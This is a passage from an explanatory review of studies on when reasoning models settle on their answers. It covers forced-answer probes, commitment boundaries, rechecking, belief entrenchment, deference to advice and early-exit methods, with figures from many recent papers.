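| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 107 | 45% |
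| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0% | 867 | 43% |
| Choosing a tool | 1.2% | 856 | 57% |

The test used 1,000 tool choices and 500 maths problems, so a test with more maths would have given a figure well above 32%. The token counts also seem to leave out questions on which the answer never changed. If the counts included those questions, nearly all the reasoning about tools would count as coming after the last change. The figure of 856 tokens therefore probably comes from about a dozen questions.

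The reasoning still mattered on tasks where most answers stayed the same. When Qwen3-4B had to answer before reasoning, its accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower on the multiple-choice questions and 60.3 points lower on the maths problems. A stable answer can also be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the smoothed answer never changed on 49% of questions, but the model got only 5.2% right overall. It therefore started with a wrong answer and kept it on at least 43% of the questions.

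A newer and larger model shows a similar pattern. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) forced an answer from Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 tokens and found that 54% of its reasoning on a hard set of problems came after its answer last changed. On an easier and more varied set, the share was 64%. Checks this far apart can miss brief changes, so the true shares may be somewhat lower.

Continuing to reason after the answer has settled can lower a model's score. In *Settle* (2026), Qwen3-4B reached the right answer and kept it in 88% of attempts at a set of competition-style maths problems, typically about a fifth of the way through. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it scored 86%, but it would have scored 94% if it had stopped as soon as a right answer became stable. Doubling the limit reduced the gap to 1.4 points, so many of the lost marks probably came from attempts that ran out of tokens before the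 model stated an answer it had already found.

### Answers that exist only because someone asked

A model made to answer partway through its reasoning may make a guess that it would not otherwise have made. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) cut chains of thought at the same points and asked for the answer in two wordings. A model that has settled on an answer should give the same answer to both wordings. When the cut fell in the first tenth of the text, the two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% when it fell in the final third.

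Such guesses can look stable. On one problem, a small version of R1 gave the wrong answer, 37, at ten readings in a row before reaching the right answer, 46. In 736 of 1,500 attempts at the same set of problems, the model settled on an answer and later abandoned it, and 84% of those 736 attempts ended correctly. Mo and colleagues examined 134 cases in which repeated agreement would have led a stopping rule to accept a wrong answer. The model had really settled on that answer in only a quarter of them. It was still working towards an answer in 57%, and the rest came from the format of the forced answer.

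An early answer can match the model's final answer by chance, especially on multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess among four options matches one time in four. Some answers that seem to have been there from the start may therefore be lucky guesses, which weakens the evidence from early readings more than the evidence from late ones.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues used confidence as well as the answers themselves. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence and recorded pᵢ, the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence i, based on the probability of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise,

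Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

If confidence runs 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.85, 0.90, 0.88, the boundary is the third sentence, where it rises by 0.70. Real chains of thought often have a jump like this. In chains of thought from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In all the chains of thought analysed, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its level with no reasoning and its final level.

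The text before the boundary seems to help the model reach its answer. In some attempts, gpt-oss-20b became fairly confident in one or more other answers before reaching its final one. These chains of thought were 688 tokens long, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Separate attempts at the same problem also tended to pass through the same intermediate answers, which would be unlikely if those answers were random.

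Where the boundary fell varied between models. Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of the text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%, depending on the set of questions. To test whether the text after the boundary mattered, Scalena and colleagues changed some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems by up to five in either direction, then forced an answer.

| Numbers changed | Answer survived changes before the boundary | Answer survived changes after it |
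|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is biased towards making the text before the boundary look more important. When the team changed numbers after the boundary, the model could still read the intact working before it. When they changed numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so the model had only the damaged working to use. A fairer test would damage the early working and leave the later text in place. The later text also affected the answers, since changing half its numbers altered 28% of them.

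The choice of examples also limits what can be concluded from the boundary. Scalena and colleagues dropped problems that the model solved without reasoning, and attempts in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This makes sense for studying how reasoning produces an answer, but it excludes the easy questions on which a model may need no reasoning. Most of the remaining attempts ended correctly, so they are of little help in estimating how often a model commits to a wrong answer.

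The boundary also depends on the model's final answer, which nobody knows while the model is still writing. A wrong answer that the model holds for half the text is an intermediate guess if the model later changes it, and the final answer otherwise. Methods that stop a model at the boundary therefore have to predict where it is.

### What an outside reader can tell

A model may be ready to answer long before its text shows any sign of an answer. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Siddharth Boppana and colleagues at Goodfire and Harvard compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning: a probe, forced answering, and an outside reader (a second language model that saw only the text so far and could decline to name an answer). They tested R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions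 that usually take several steps.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were well above chance from the beginning, while the outside reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by subtracting the rate at which the probe's accuracy rose over the course of the text from the rate at which the reader's did. If the reader's accuracy rose from 35% to 95% while the probe's rose from 85% to 95%, the difference would be 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A difference near zero means that the model's leaning became easier to detect with the probe and from the text at about the same rate.

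| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| R1 on MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1 on GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS on MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS on GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Goodfire calls the reasoning on the easy questions "performative" because it reads like a search for an answer that the model could already give, but says the word isn't meant to imply deception. The gap between when the model could give its answer and when a reader can identify it from the text also depends on the reader. One that waits for an explicit conclusion will identify the answer later than one that picks up hints.

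Model size also mattered. On the same MMLU questions, the probe could predict the full-sized R1's answer early in the text, but for the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy started near chance and improved mostly in the second half. The large model can probably recall many answers that the small one has to work out.

### What "Wait" signals

Chains of thought often contain phrases such as "Wait" or "Aha", which look like changes of mind. Boppana and colleagues had a language model label every step in which R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation. In MMLU responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, 2.0% of steps had such a label, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. "Wait" is therefore only weak evidence that the model was unsure at some point in the response.

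Reconsideration phrases are an even weaker guide to when the answer changes. For R1 on MMLU, they were twice as common just after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this was not true on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the phrases tended to come before the shifts. These results also changed substantially when the team varied how large a shift had to be to count, or how close the phrase had to be to the shift. Scalena and colleagues similarly found that sentences opening with "wait" or "but" were about as common after the commitment boundary as before it.

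Some of these moments mark real corrections. On the Python question that Goodfire uses as an example of genuine reasoning, R1 went through the options and the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a different answer. A rule that stopped the model at 90% confidence would have prevented the correction.

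### How often rechecking changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied the answers that models write down during their reasoning without being forced to answer. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, and had another language model mark every line that proposed an answer. People who checked 426 of these proposals judged about 94% to be marked correctly. Kang and colleagues call the text between one proposed answer and the next a reflection.

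More than 90% of reflections kept the same answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Averaged over the five sets, the final answer was only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first proposed answer, although the text after that first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens.

Counting how many reflections change the answer makes rechecking look less useful than it is. Suppose a model proposes a wrong answer, corrects it, and then confirms the new answer three times. Only one of its four reflections changed the answer, but without it the model would have got the question wrong. A small gain in accuracy can also remove a large share of the errors. On MATH-500, the easiest set, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 92.2% at the first proposal to 97.4% at the end, and the full-sized R1's rose from 95.2% to 98.4%, which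 in both cases removed two-thirds of the errors.

The averages hide large differences between problem sets. Mistral's Magistral Small gained 8.6 points on OlympiadBench but only 0.4 on one year's AIME. A small model trained on R1's output lost 2.1 points on another competition. Some apparent corrections may also be false, because the model that marked the proposals could have mistaken an intermediate result for an answer.

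Kang and colleagues point out that models recheck more on easy problems than on hard ones. Qwen3-8B proposed an answer about seven times per response on MATH-500, but fewer than four times on the harder AIME 2025, where its later text removed only 9% of its errors. This surprising pattern would make sense if a check is more likely to find a slip in a short calculation than a flaw in a long proof, since the model would then be rechecking most on the problems where checks are most useful.

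### What training on rechecking teaches

Rechecking adds little accuracy, yet models improve when developers train them on long responses full of it. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took correct solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each solution after the first proposed answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the original model finish each version. They then trained two small models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, on each of the six sets. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the most rechecking covered 3,405 problems, while the set with the least covered 6,754.

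Models trained on Qwen3-8B solutions cut off at the sixth answer were, on average, 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on solutions cut off at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and better rechecking for 0.3, although the models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response. With solutions from R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which rechecking accounted for 1.15, so its contribution was small but not always negligible.

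Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks show the model several ways to solve each problem, which helps it get new problems right the first time. Their data fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because the training sets also differed in the number of problems and the length of the solutions.

They also tried to teach the models to correct wrong answers by imitating examples. For each of 6,000 problems, they had one solution that fixed a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer, and they varied the share of corrections in the training data from none to all. This made almost no difference. After a wrong proposal, the next proposal was right about 5% of the time for the Meta model and 4% for the Alibaba model, however many corrections they had seen.

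Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. In two models that the team compared before and after this training, better first answers accounted for gains of 7.7 and 4.6 points, and rechecking for only 0.1 and 0.3. Because this training rewards only the final answer, a model can increase its reward just by improving its first answer.

### Difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues conclude that surplus reasoning depends on how hard the question is for the model, while Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more. Much of the disagreement arises because they measured different things. Boppana and colleagues compared the model's leaning with what a reader could infer from the text, and Scalena and colleagues looked for a jump in confidence. Scalena and colleagues also dropped problems that a model could solve without reasoning. This removed many of the easy questions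 on which Boppana and colleagues found the largest gap, which made an effect of difficulty harder to detect.

We can compare the two factors with a single measure, the share of tokens that each model wrote before its first proposed answer. The figures below are calculated from the average token counts that Kang and colleagues report in *First Try Matters*.

| Model | MATH-500 (easier) | AIME 2025 (harder) |
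|---|---|---|
| Magistral Small | 37% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51% | 77% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73% | 83% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75% | 90% |

Every model reached its first answer later on the harder set, by 10 to 32 percentage points. The models also differed by up to 38 points on the easier set and 21 on the harder one. Question difficulty and the choice of model both matter, and in these data neither dominates. Even Boppana's results show a difference between models on hard questions, where the gap was 0.227 for GPT-OSS but only 0.012 for R1. A developer therefore can't carry a cut-off point, such as a fifth of the way through, from one model to another or from easy questions to hard ones.

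### Checks that could have failed

Reasoning after a model's last change of answer can still be useful, because it may include a check for mistakes, and nobody knows beforehand whether a check will find one. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, then uses 200 tokens to check each answer. The checks correct half of the 100 errors and leave every right answer unchanged. The answer stays the same on 950 questions, so 95% of the checking tokens come after the last change, but without the checks the model would make 100 errors instead of 50. The model uses 4,000 checking tokens per correction, which may be worthwhile for a medical question but not for a quiz.

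The last-switch index doesn't distinguish a useful check from a worthless one that only repeats the original mistake, because both can leave the answer unchanged. The gains on MATH-500 show that at least some of the checks there could catch mistakes. Goodfire notes that if accuracy is all that matters, it may be rational for a model to keep reasoning even when it is confident.

Text after the last change may also have effects that forced answering doesn't measure. Scalena and colleagues suggest that it could adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions. A rise from 70% to 95% confidence in the right answer is useful if the question would have gone to a human expert at 70%.

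Another way to measure commitment is to let the model continue many times from the same point in its reasoning. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) defines stability as the share of these continuations that reach the original final answer. Stability is a closer measure of commitment than a forced answer because it shows whether further reasoning would change the answer. Correct answers did not always have higher stability than wrong ones, so a wrong answer can also become stable early.

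Even 20 identical continuations may all repeat the same error. To find out whether the checks work, someone has to give the model an answer they know is wrong and see whether the checks catch the error.

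## Whether models revise a first answer that is wrong

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted known errors in correct solutions to AIME problems. They deleted the sentences that announced the result and changed any remaining mention of the right answer by 1 or 10. They then made the altered solution the opening of the model's own chain of thought, followed by the word "Alternatively" to prompt the model to try another approach. In the control condition, they left the number correct.

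| Model | Accuracy, right number | Accuracy, wrong number | Tokens written, right number | Tokens written, wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 946 | 1,120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 7,930 | 8,087 |

The wrong number hardly changed how much the models wrote. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000 tokens with or without it, plenty to work through a competition problem again, but still got 63% of the answers wrong when its opening contained the wrong number. It also got 29% wrong when its opening contained the right number, so further reasoning sometimes led it away from a correct answer.

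Because real first steps rarely look like a finished solution with one number changed, Liao and colleagues also cut ordinary chains of thought at the first "Alternatively" and forced an answer there. When that answer was wrong, final answers were 40% less accurate on average than when it was right. Hard questions must explain some of this drop, since they produce errors at both points, but it was still 33% on questions the model usually got right. On a benchmark the team built from faulty first steps, eight models lost at most 11.4%. The damage from an early error therefore seems to depend a lot on the kind of error.

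Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested whether models that can identify a bad start can also recover from it. They used small versions of R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters and four kinds of bad start: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly different question, and a wrong solution to the right question. When asked, the models usually identified that a passage about photosynthesis did not address a problem about polynomials. But when a similar passage opened their own reasoning, they often continued it. Larger models were no better than smaller ones at recovering from a short irrelevant opening, and were sometimes worse.

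The models had trouble spotting wrong solutions even when they were looking for them. They did worse at judging a solution than at solving the problem from scratch, though the comparison is a little unfair because the judging instructions told them not to solve the problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution raised accuracy a lot, but accuracy stayed well below what the models achieved when they started from scratch.

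### When the same wrong answer comes back

A drawback of planted text is that the model didn't write it. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) studied models' own mistakes. They asked for a direct answer, then had the same model solve the question with full reasoning, and counted how often it repeated a wrong first answer. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam, MuSR tests reasoning about short stories, and DetectBench tests whether a model can find and combine hidden clues.

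| Model | Test | First answer wrong | Same wrong answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 52% | 26% of these |
| Qwen3-8B | MuSR | 42% | 62% of these |
| Qwen3-8B | DetectBench | 44% | 36% of these |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MMLU-Pro | 41% | 32% of these |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MuSR | 38% | 59% of these |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | DetectBench | 39% | 35% of these |

Qwen3-8B gave a wrong first answer and kept it after full reasoning on about 14% of all MMLU-Pro questions and 26% of all MuSR questions. Its final answers were wrong on 29% and 40% of questions, so about half of its final errors on MMLU-Pro and two-thirds on MuSR repeated its first answer.

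The 62% looks much worse than the 26%, but the number of options makes them hard to compare. If reasoning gets a share w of these questions wrong again and spreads its errors evenly over the n − 1 wrong options, it will repeat the original error in

w / (n − 1)

of cases. With ten options, as on most MMLU-Pro questions, this is at most 11%, so 26% is far more than evenly spread errors could produce. With two options, there is only one way to be wrong, and even a coin flip would repeat the error half the time. MuSR questions have only a few options, so much of the 62% could come from models simply getting hard questions wrong twice.

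Even if a model repeats an error more often than this baseline, that doesn't show that the first answer caused the second. The model may be prone to choosing the same wrong option on every attempt. Shen and Yao found support for this explanation when they sampled 20 answers per question and looked at cases where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers were concentrated on one option much more than if they had been spread evenly, and on many questions they were all the same. If a misconception produces the same error in separate attempts, delaying the commitment will not help.

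Taking a vote among repeated attempts won't help either, for a reason that Shen and Yao express as a margin:

Δ = p − κ(1 − p).

Here p is the share of attempts that are right, and κ is the share of wrong attempts that give the most common wrong answer. If 40% of attempts are right and half of the wrong ones give the same answer, Δ is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and a large enough vote will pick the right answer. If 90% of the wrong ones give the same answer, Δ is 0.4 − 0.54 = −0.14, and adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

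A first guess can also lead a model to waste effort when its reasoning contradicts the guess. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Shen and Yao cite, reports that reasoning models form a preliminary answer early and recheck excessively when their reasoning conflicts with it. Some rechecking makes sense, because two different answers can't both be right. But if the guess persists after repeated checks, so does the conflict, and a model that rechecks because of the conflict would have no reason to stop.

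### Asking models that haven't seen the answer

When a model changes its answer partway through, it is bad at choosing between the old answer and the new one. Shen and Yao showed Qwen3-8B its final answer and one from partway through its reasoning, at a point where it had been confident, without saying which was which. When the two differed, it chose the final answer 98% of the time on MuSR and 95% on MMLU-Pro. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer 0% of the time on MuSR and 7% on MMLU-Pro. Three other models that read both chains of thought also mostly chose the final answer.

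The remedy is to have the three other models solve the question without seeing either answer or each other's work. If at least two agree on a third answer, the method uses that one. Otherwise, it keeps whichever candidate has more support. Across seven tests, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 70.8% to 73.8% and that of Qwen3-8B from 72.5% to 75.0%. The method used about 2.6 times as many tokens as ordinary reasoning, even though it called on the other models for only about 17% of questions.

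The gain could come from the other models being better rather than independent. When Shen and Yao replaced them with three fresh copies of Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the disputed questions fell from 54% to 19% on one test and from 56% to 51% on another. Either explanation fits this drop, because the copies are less independent and possibly also weaker. Better evidence comes from using the original three models with an 80-billion-parameter model. They still raised its accuracy by 2.5 points on MuSR and 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, although this stronger model had less to gain.

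The method also misses the errors that seem most worrying, those where a model gives the same wrong answer throughout. It calls on other models only when the earlier and final answers differ, so it returns these wrong answers unchecked.

### When a model can see its own first answer

In the experiments on people, participants gave less weight to contradictory evidence after they had made a choice. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment on models. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%, and chose again. On half of the trials it could see its first answer. On the rest, the experimenters had replaced that answer with "xx", so the model had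 no record of its choice, which would be impossible to arrange with people.

The model changed its answer less often when it could see it, although seeing it gave the model no new information about the city. It changed 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice opposed its first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When the experimenters blanked out the advice, Gemma's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated with the answer hidden. With the answer visible, Gemma was overconfident by 21 percentage points and never changed its answer.

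Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying the answer in front of it. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, which it always got right, and then showed it the wrong answer as if it were its own. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its real ones, so it was still reading the question. This rules out copying on questions that the model can easily solve. Copying might still play a part on questions such as an obscure city's latitude, where the model has much less to check the visible answer against.

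The team also considered whether models might give more weight to anything written in the prompt than to what they have to remember. They invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that it contained the facts as well as the first answer. The bias remained. Models changed their answer 33.2% of the time when it was hidden and 17.2% of the time when it was visible.

The effect of seeing the first answer disappeared when the experimenters attributed that answer to a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% of the time when it was visible. A rational reasoner would instead give more weight to another model's answer than to a reminder of its own, because another model's answer is partly independent evidence.

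Newer models seem to share this bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six recent open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating reduced the overconfidence without retraining. Kumaran and colleagues also found a preference for visible answers in GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so reasoning before answering does not necessarily remove this preference.

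### Too much weight on contrary advice

Gemma was stubborn about its visible answers, but it also gave opposing advice too much weight. If a model is confident in answer b with probability P, and an adviser with accuracy q recommends a instead, the model's confidence in b should become

P(1 − q) / [P(1 − q) + (1 − P)q].

Someone who is 80% sure of an answer and hears the opposite from an adviser who is right 70% of the time should drop to 63%. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence dropped on average 2.58 times as much as it should have after opposing advice. In this example, it would fall to 37% and switch answers. It reacted to supporting advice only about 1.1 times as strongly as it should have.

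The thresholds for switching show the same problem without relying on an average of ratios, which can be misleading because a trial on which the correct change is tiny can produce a huge ratio. An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-way choice is no better than a coin flip and should be ignored. But when its first answer was hidden, Gemma followed such an adviser more than half the time unless its confidence in that answer was at least 77%. For an adviser who was right 60% of the time, the threshold was 92%, although 60% would have been enough.

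Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential. But deference alone would make a model overreact to agreement too, and Gemma barely did. Its overreaction to opposing advice and its bias toward a visible first answer partly cancelled out. Opposing advice left it 30 points underconfident in its first answer when that answer was hidden, but 9 points overconfident when it was visible.

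The experiment measures how often the model changed its answer, not how often it corrected a wrong one. The adviser's stated accuracy was fictitious, and its advice depended on the model's answer rather than on which latitude was right. A good adviser would contradict wrong answers more often than right ones.

In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave model agents either helpful or misleading advice as they navigated two grids. The agents reached the goal 78.8% of the time with helpful advice and 3.8% with misleading advice. The test had no condition without advice, so it can't show how much of this difference came from help and how much from harm. The team therefore ran a second test with 96 maps, in which the models could see the full map and all the rewards, which was enough information to reject misleading advice. Misleading advice still reduced success by 19 percentage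 points for Cohere's Command A and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini.

### Updates that are too easy to predict

Most questions that people argue about have no answer key, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is being stubborn or is just right. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, get around this with a property of rational belief. Someone who expects to be 80% sure of something after thinking about it should be 80% sure already. They may well change their mind, but they can't know in which direction. If b is a starting belief and Δb is the change that follows, then

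E[Δb | b] = 0

for every b. The team tests this by fitting a straight line to many questions,

Δb = β₀ + Mb + error,

and calls the slope M the Martingale Score. Suppose a model starts at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on four questions and moves by −6, −2, +2 and +6 percentage points. Each belief moves further in the direction it already leaned, which is belief entrenchment, and M is 0.2. For a rational reasoner, it would average zero.

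He et al. tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a research paper, given its reviews. GPT-4o read each chain of thought and assigned a belief after every step. These are the scores per step without special instructions.

| Model | Forecasts | Opinions | Paper reviews |
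|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

These effects can build up over a chain of thought. If every step pushed beliefs 10% further from the midpoint, a belief of 60% would reach 66% after five steps. Of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and topic that used a chain of thought, 51 had a positive score. Telling models to consider that they might be wrong barely helped, lowering the average score from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072. The average was 0.082 when models were told to argue only for their existing view. Debate between two copies of a model reduced entrenchment overall. Across the study, only R1 did clearly better than the other models.

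On forecasts, more entrenched setups were also less accurate. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where 0 is perfect and always forecasting 50% gets 0.25. Setups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, while those near 0.04 did worse. The arithmetic gives reason to expect some link. If events that a model rates at 70% happen 70% of the time, its Brier score on them is 0.21, and raising those forecasts to 80% with no new information increases it to 0.22. The team acknowledges that it did not demonstrate the link for paper reviews.

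### What the Martingale Score can miss

The slope, M, has to be read together with the line's intercept. If beliefs of 20% fall by 10 points and beliefs of 80% fall by 2 points, M is positive, even though the higher belief has moved towards the middle. M is zero if every belief rises by 5 points, even though the changes are perfectly predictable.

A positive score can also come from an underconfident first answer. A model that assigns 60% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time should become more confident as it reasons. This increase would count as entrenchment, even though it improved calibration. The forecasting results suggest that underconfidence isn't the main explanation in that setting, since more entrenched setups had worse Brier scores.

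Using another model to estimate beliefs adds two kinds of error, which push in opposite directions. If GPT-4o's estimate of a starting belief happens to be too high, the next estimate will probably be lower, so random errors make beliefs seem to move back towards the middle. If these errors are independent from step to step, the measured score is

(MV − E) / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the true starting beliefs and E is the variance of the errors. With a typical spread of 25 percentage points in the beliefs and 5 in the errors, a perfectly rational model would score −0.038. Random error therefore can't explain the positive scores, and may hide some entrenchment. An observed score of 0.037, the average for forecasts, would mean a true score of about 0.08.

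Systematic error is a bigger threat. Suppose that, from start to finish, a model is 80% sure of "yes" on one question and 20% sure on another. GPT-4o might infer 70% and 30% from the cautious opening lines, then 80% and 20% once it reads the conclusions. M would be 0.5, although the model's belief never changed. The instructions make this more likely because they ask GPT-4o for its own belief as an outside observer, not for its estimate of the model's belief, so a one-sided argument could gradually persuade GPT-4o while the model's belief stayed the same.

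He and colleagues checked GPT-4o's estimates against those of three other models and two people, and found correlations of 0.72 to 0.88. This agreement shows that the estimates are not arbitrary, but all the readers could still be too cautious about the opening lines. One could test for this by stopping the chain of thought at each step, forcing an answer, and calculating the score from the model's own probabilities.

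### Agents that settle on an early reading

An early mistake matters more for agents, which act as well as answer. An agent that misreads a question may search for the wrong thing, and its later steps will then depend on what it found. At the data company Snowflake, Mehta and Datta (*When Agents Commit Too Soon*, 2026) looked for signs of this. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions by searching for and retrieving documents, ran each question ten times, and measured how similar the model's activations at the fourth step were across runs. On questions where the activations were more similar, the total number of steps varied less (a correlation of −0.35).

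The experiments in *When Agents Commit Too Soon* don't fully support an abstract posted for it in June, which described agents that settle on a reading early and spend the rest of the run defending it. Mehta and Datta say that they never directly observed an agent reject a correction. Much of the correlation between similar activations and similar behavior arises because runs that retrieve the same documents are alike in both. The correlation disappeared once the team accounted for overlap in the full text of those documents, and it was also close to zero on the hard questions.

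The study shows that agreement between runs is poor evidence of a right answer. Llama got 64 questions right in all ten runs, but got 23 wrong in all ten. Its activations were about as similar on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer (0.93) as on those it usually got right (0.90). Telling it to commit to a strategy made its behaviour 28% less variable than inserting neutral text of the same length did, with no detectable change in accuracy. A developer who used consistency as a sign that an agent could stop early would therefore accept many of the mistakes it repeats most consistently.

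### How a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

In most of the experiments where models kept a wrong answer, they had to think of any objections themselves, while in those where they changed their answer, someone else supplied the objection. A model on its own may never think of the objection that would change its answer, but it gives too much weight to an adviser's objections.

How often a model changes its answers doesn't by itself show whether it is good at revising, because a model that is easily swayed may also give up right answers. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 two-choice questions right and an adviser then contradicts every answer. If the model switches 85% of the time, whether it was right or wrong, it will finish with about 33 right. If it switches 39% of the time, it will finish with about 55. If the adviser contradicts only the 25 wrong answers, the model would fix about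 21 of them at the 85% rate and about 10 at the 39% rate. Researchers need to raise equally strong objections to right and wrong answers and compare how often the model switches in each case.

The most promising approach for a developer is to get a second answer, preferably from a different model, without showing the model the first answer or any advice. Hiding the first answer removes the model's bias toward it, but the advice should be withheld too, because Gemma was most easily swayed when its answer was hidden and the advice opposed it. If the two answers differ, the question is worth more thought. If they agree, the case for stopping is stronger, though two models with the same misconception will also agree.

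## Letting a model skip reasoning or stop it early

Researchers were building neural networks that stop early on easy inputs years before reasoning models existed. Recurrent networks process an input by repeatedly updating an internal state, and most make the same number of updates for every input. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) adds an output called a halting unit, which produces a number between 0 and 1 after each step. The network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. Its answer is an average of the outputs from all the steps, weighted by the halting numbers, except that the last step gets whatever is left of 1. If the numbers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after three steps and weights them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

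A network that paid nothing for extra steps would take as many as it could. Graves therefore trained it to minimise

L + τ(N + R),

where L is the ordinary error, N is the number of steps, R is the weight of the last step and τ is the price of a step. The example above would add 3.2τ to the error. The price plays the same role as the penalty per clue in the theory of when to stop thinking.

In one test, networks had to tell whether a list of 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. Networks without the halting unit got almost 40% of lists wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks with the unit and a time penalty of 0.03 or less had an average error below 5%. On Wikipedia text, the method hardly improved predictions, but the network took more steps at the spaces between words and the ends of sentences, where the next character is harder to predict.

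The results depended heavily on τ, and Graves found no good way to choose it. When he instead penalized the expected number of steps, treating each halting number as the chance of stopping at that step, networks put nearly all the probability on the first step and then kept computing. They made the last output so large that it dominated the average despite its tiny weight, so the penalty stayed small even though the computation was long. Another difficulty, illustrated in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017), is that Graves's original penalty jumps suddenly at some values of the halting numbers.

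*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, or CALM (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022), applied early exit to the layers of a language model. After each layer, the model computes a confidence score for its next token. If the score reaches a threshold, the model outputs that token and skips the remaining layers. The score can be the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, the similarity between the activations of successive layers, or the output of a small trained classifier. In an eight-layer model, exiting at the first layer whose predicted token matched the full model's would have used an average of 1.53 layers and lowered a standard score for summary quality from 38.32 to 38.24.

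Real confidence scores are less reliable than that ideal, but CALM still made models up to three times as fast. Because an early wrong token can throw off everything after it, the threshold starts high and relaxes as the text goes on. A setting of 0.8, for example, starts at 0.82 and falls towards 0.72. Schuster and colleagues choose the setting on sample prompts so that

P(average difference from the full model's text ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε.

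Setting δ to 0.1 and ε to 0.05 gives 95% confidence that the average difference between the early-exit text and the full model's text is at most 0.1. This version of the guarantee covers agreement with the full model, so reproducing its mistakes counts as a success. A less strict version compares both texts with reference answers and limits how much worse the early-exit text can be, so its wording can differ from the full model's.

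### Learning whether to reason

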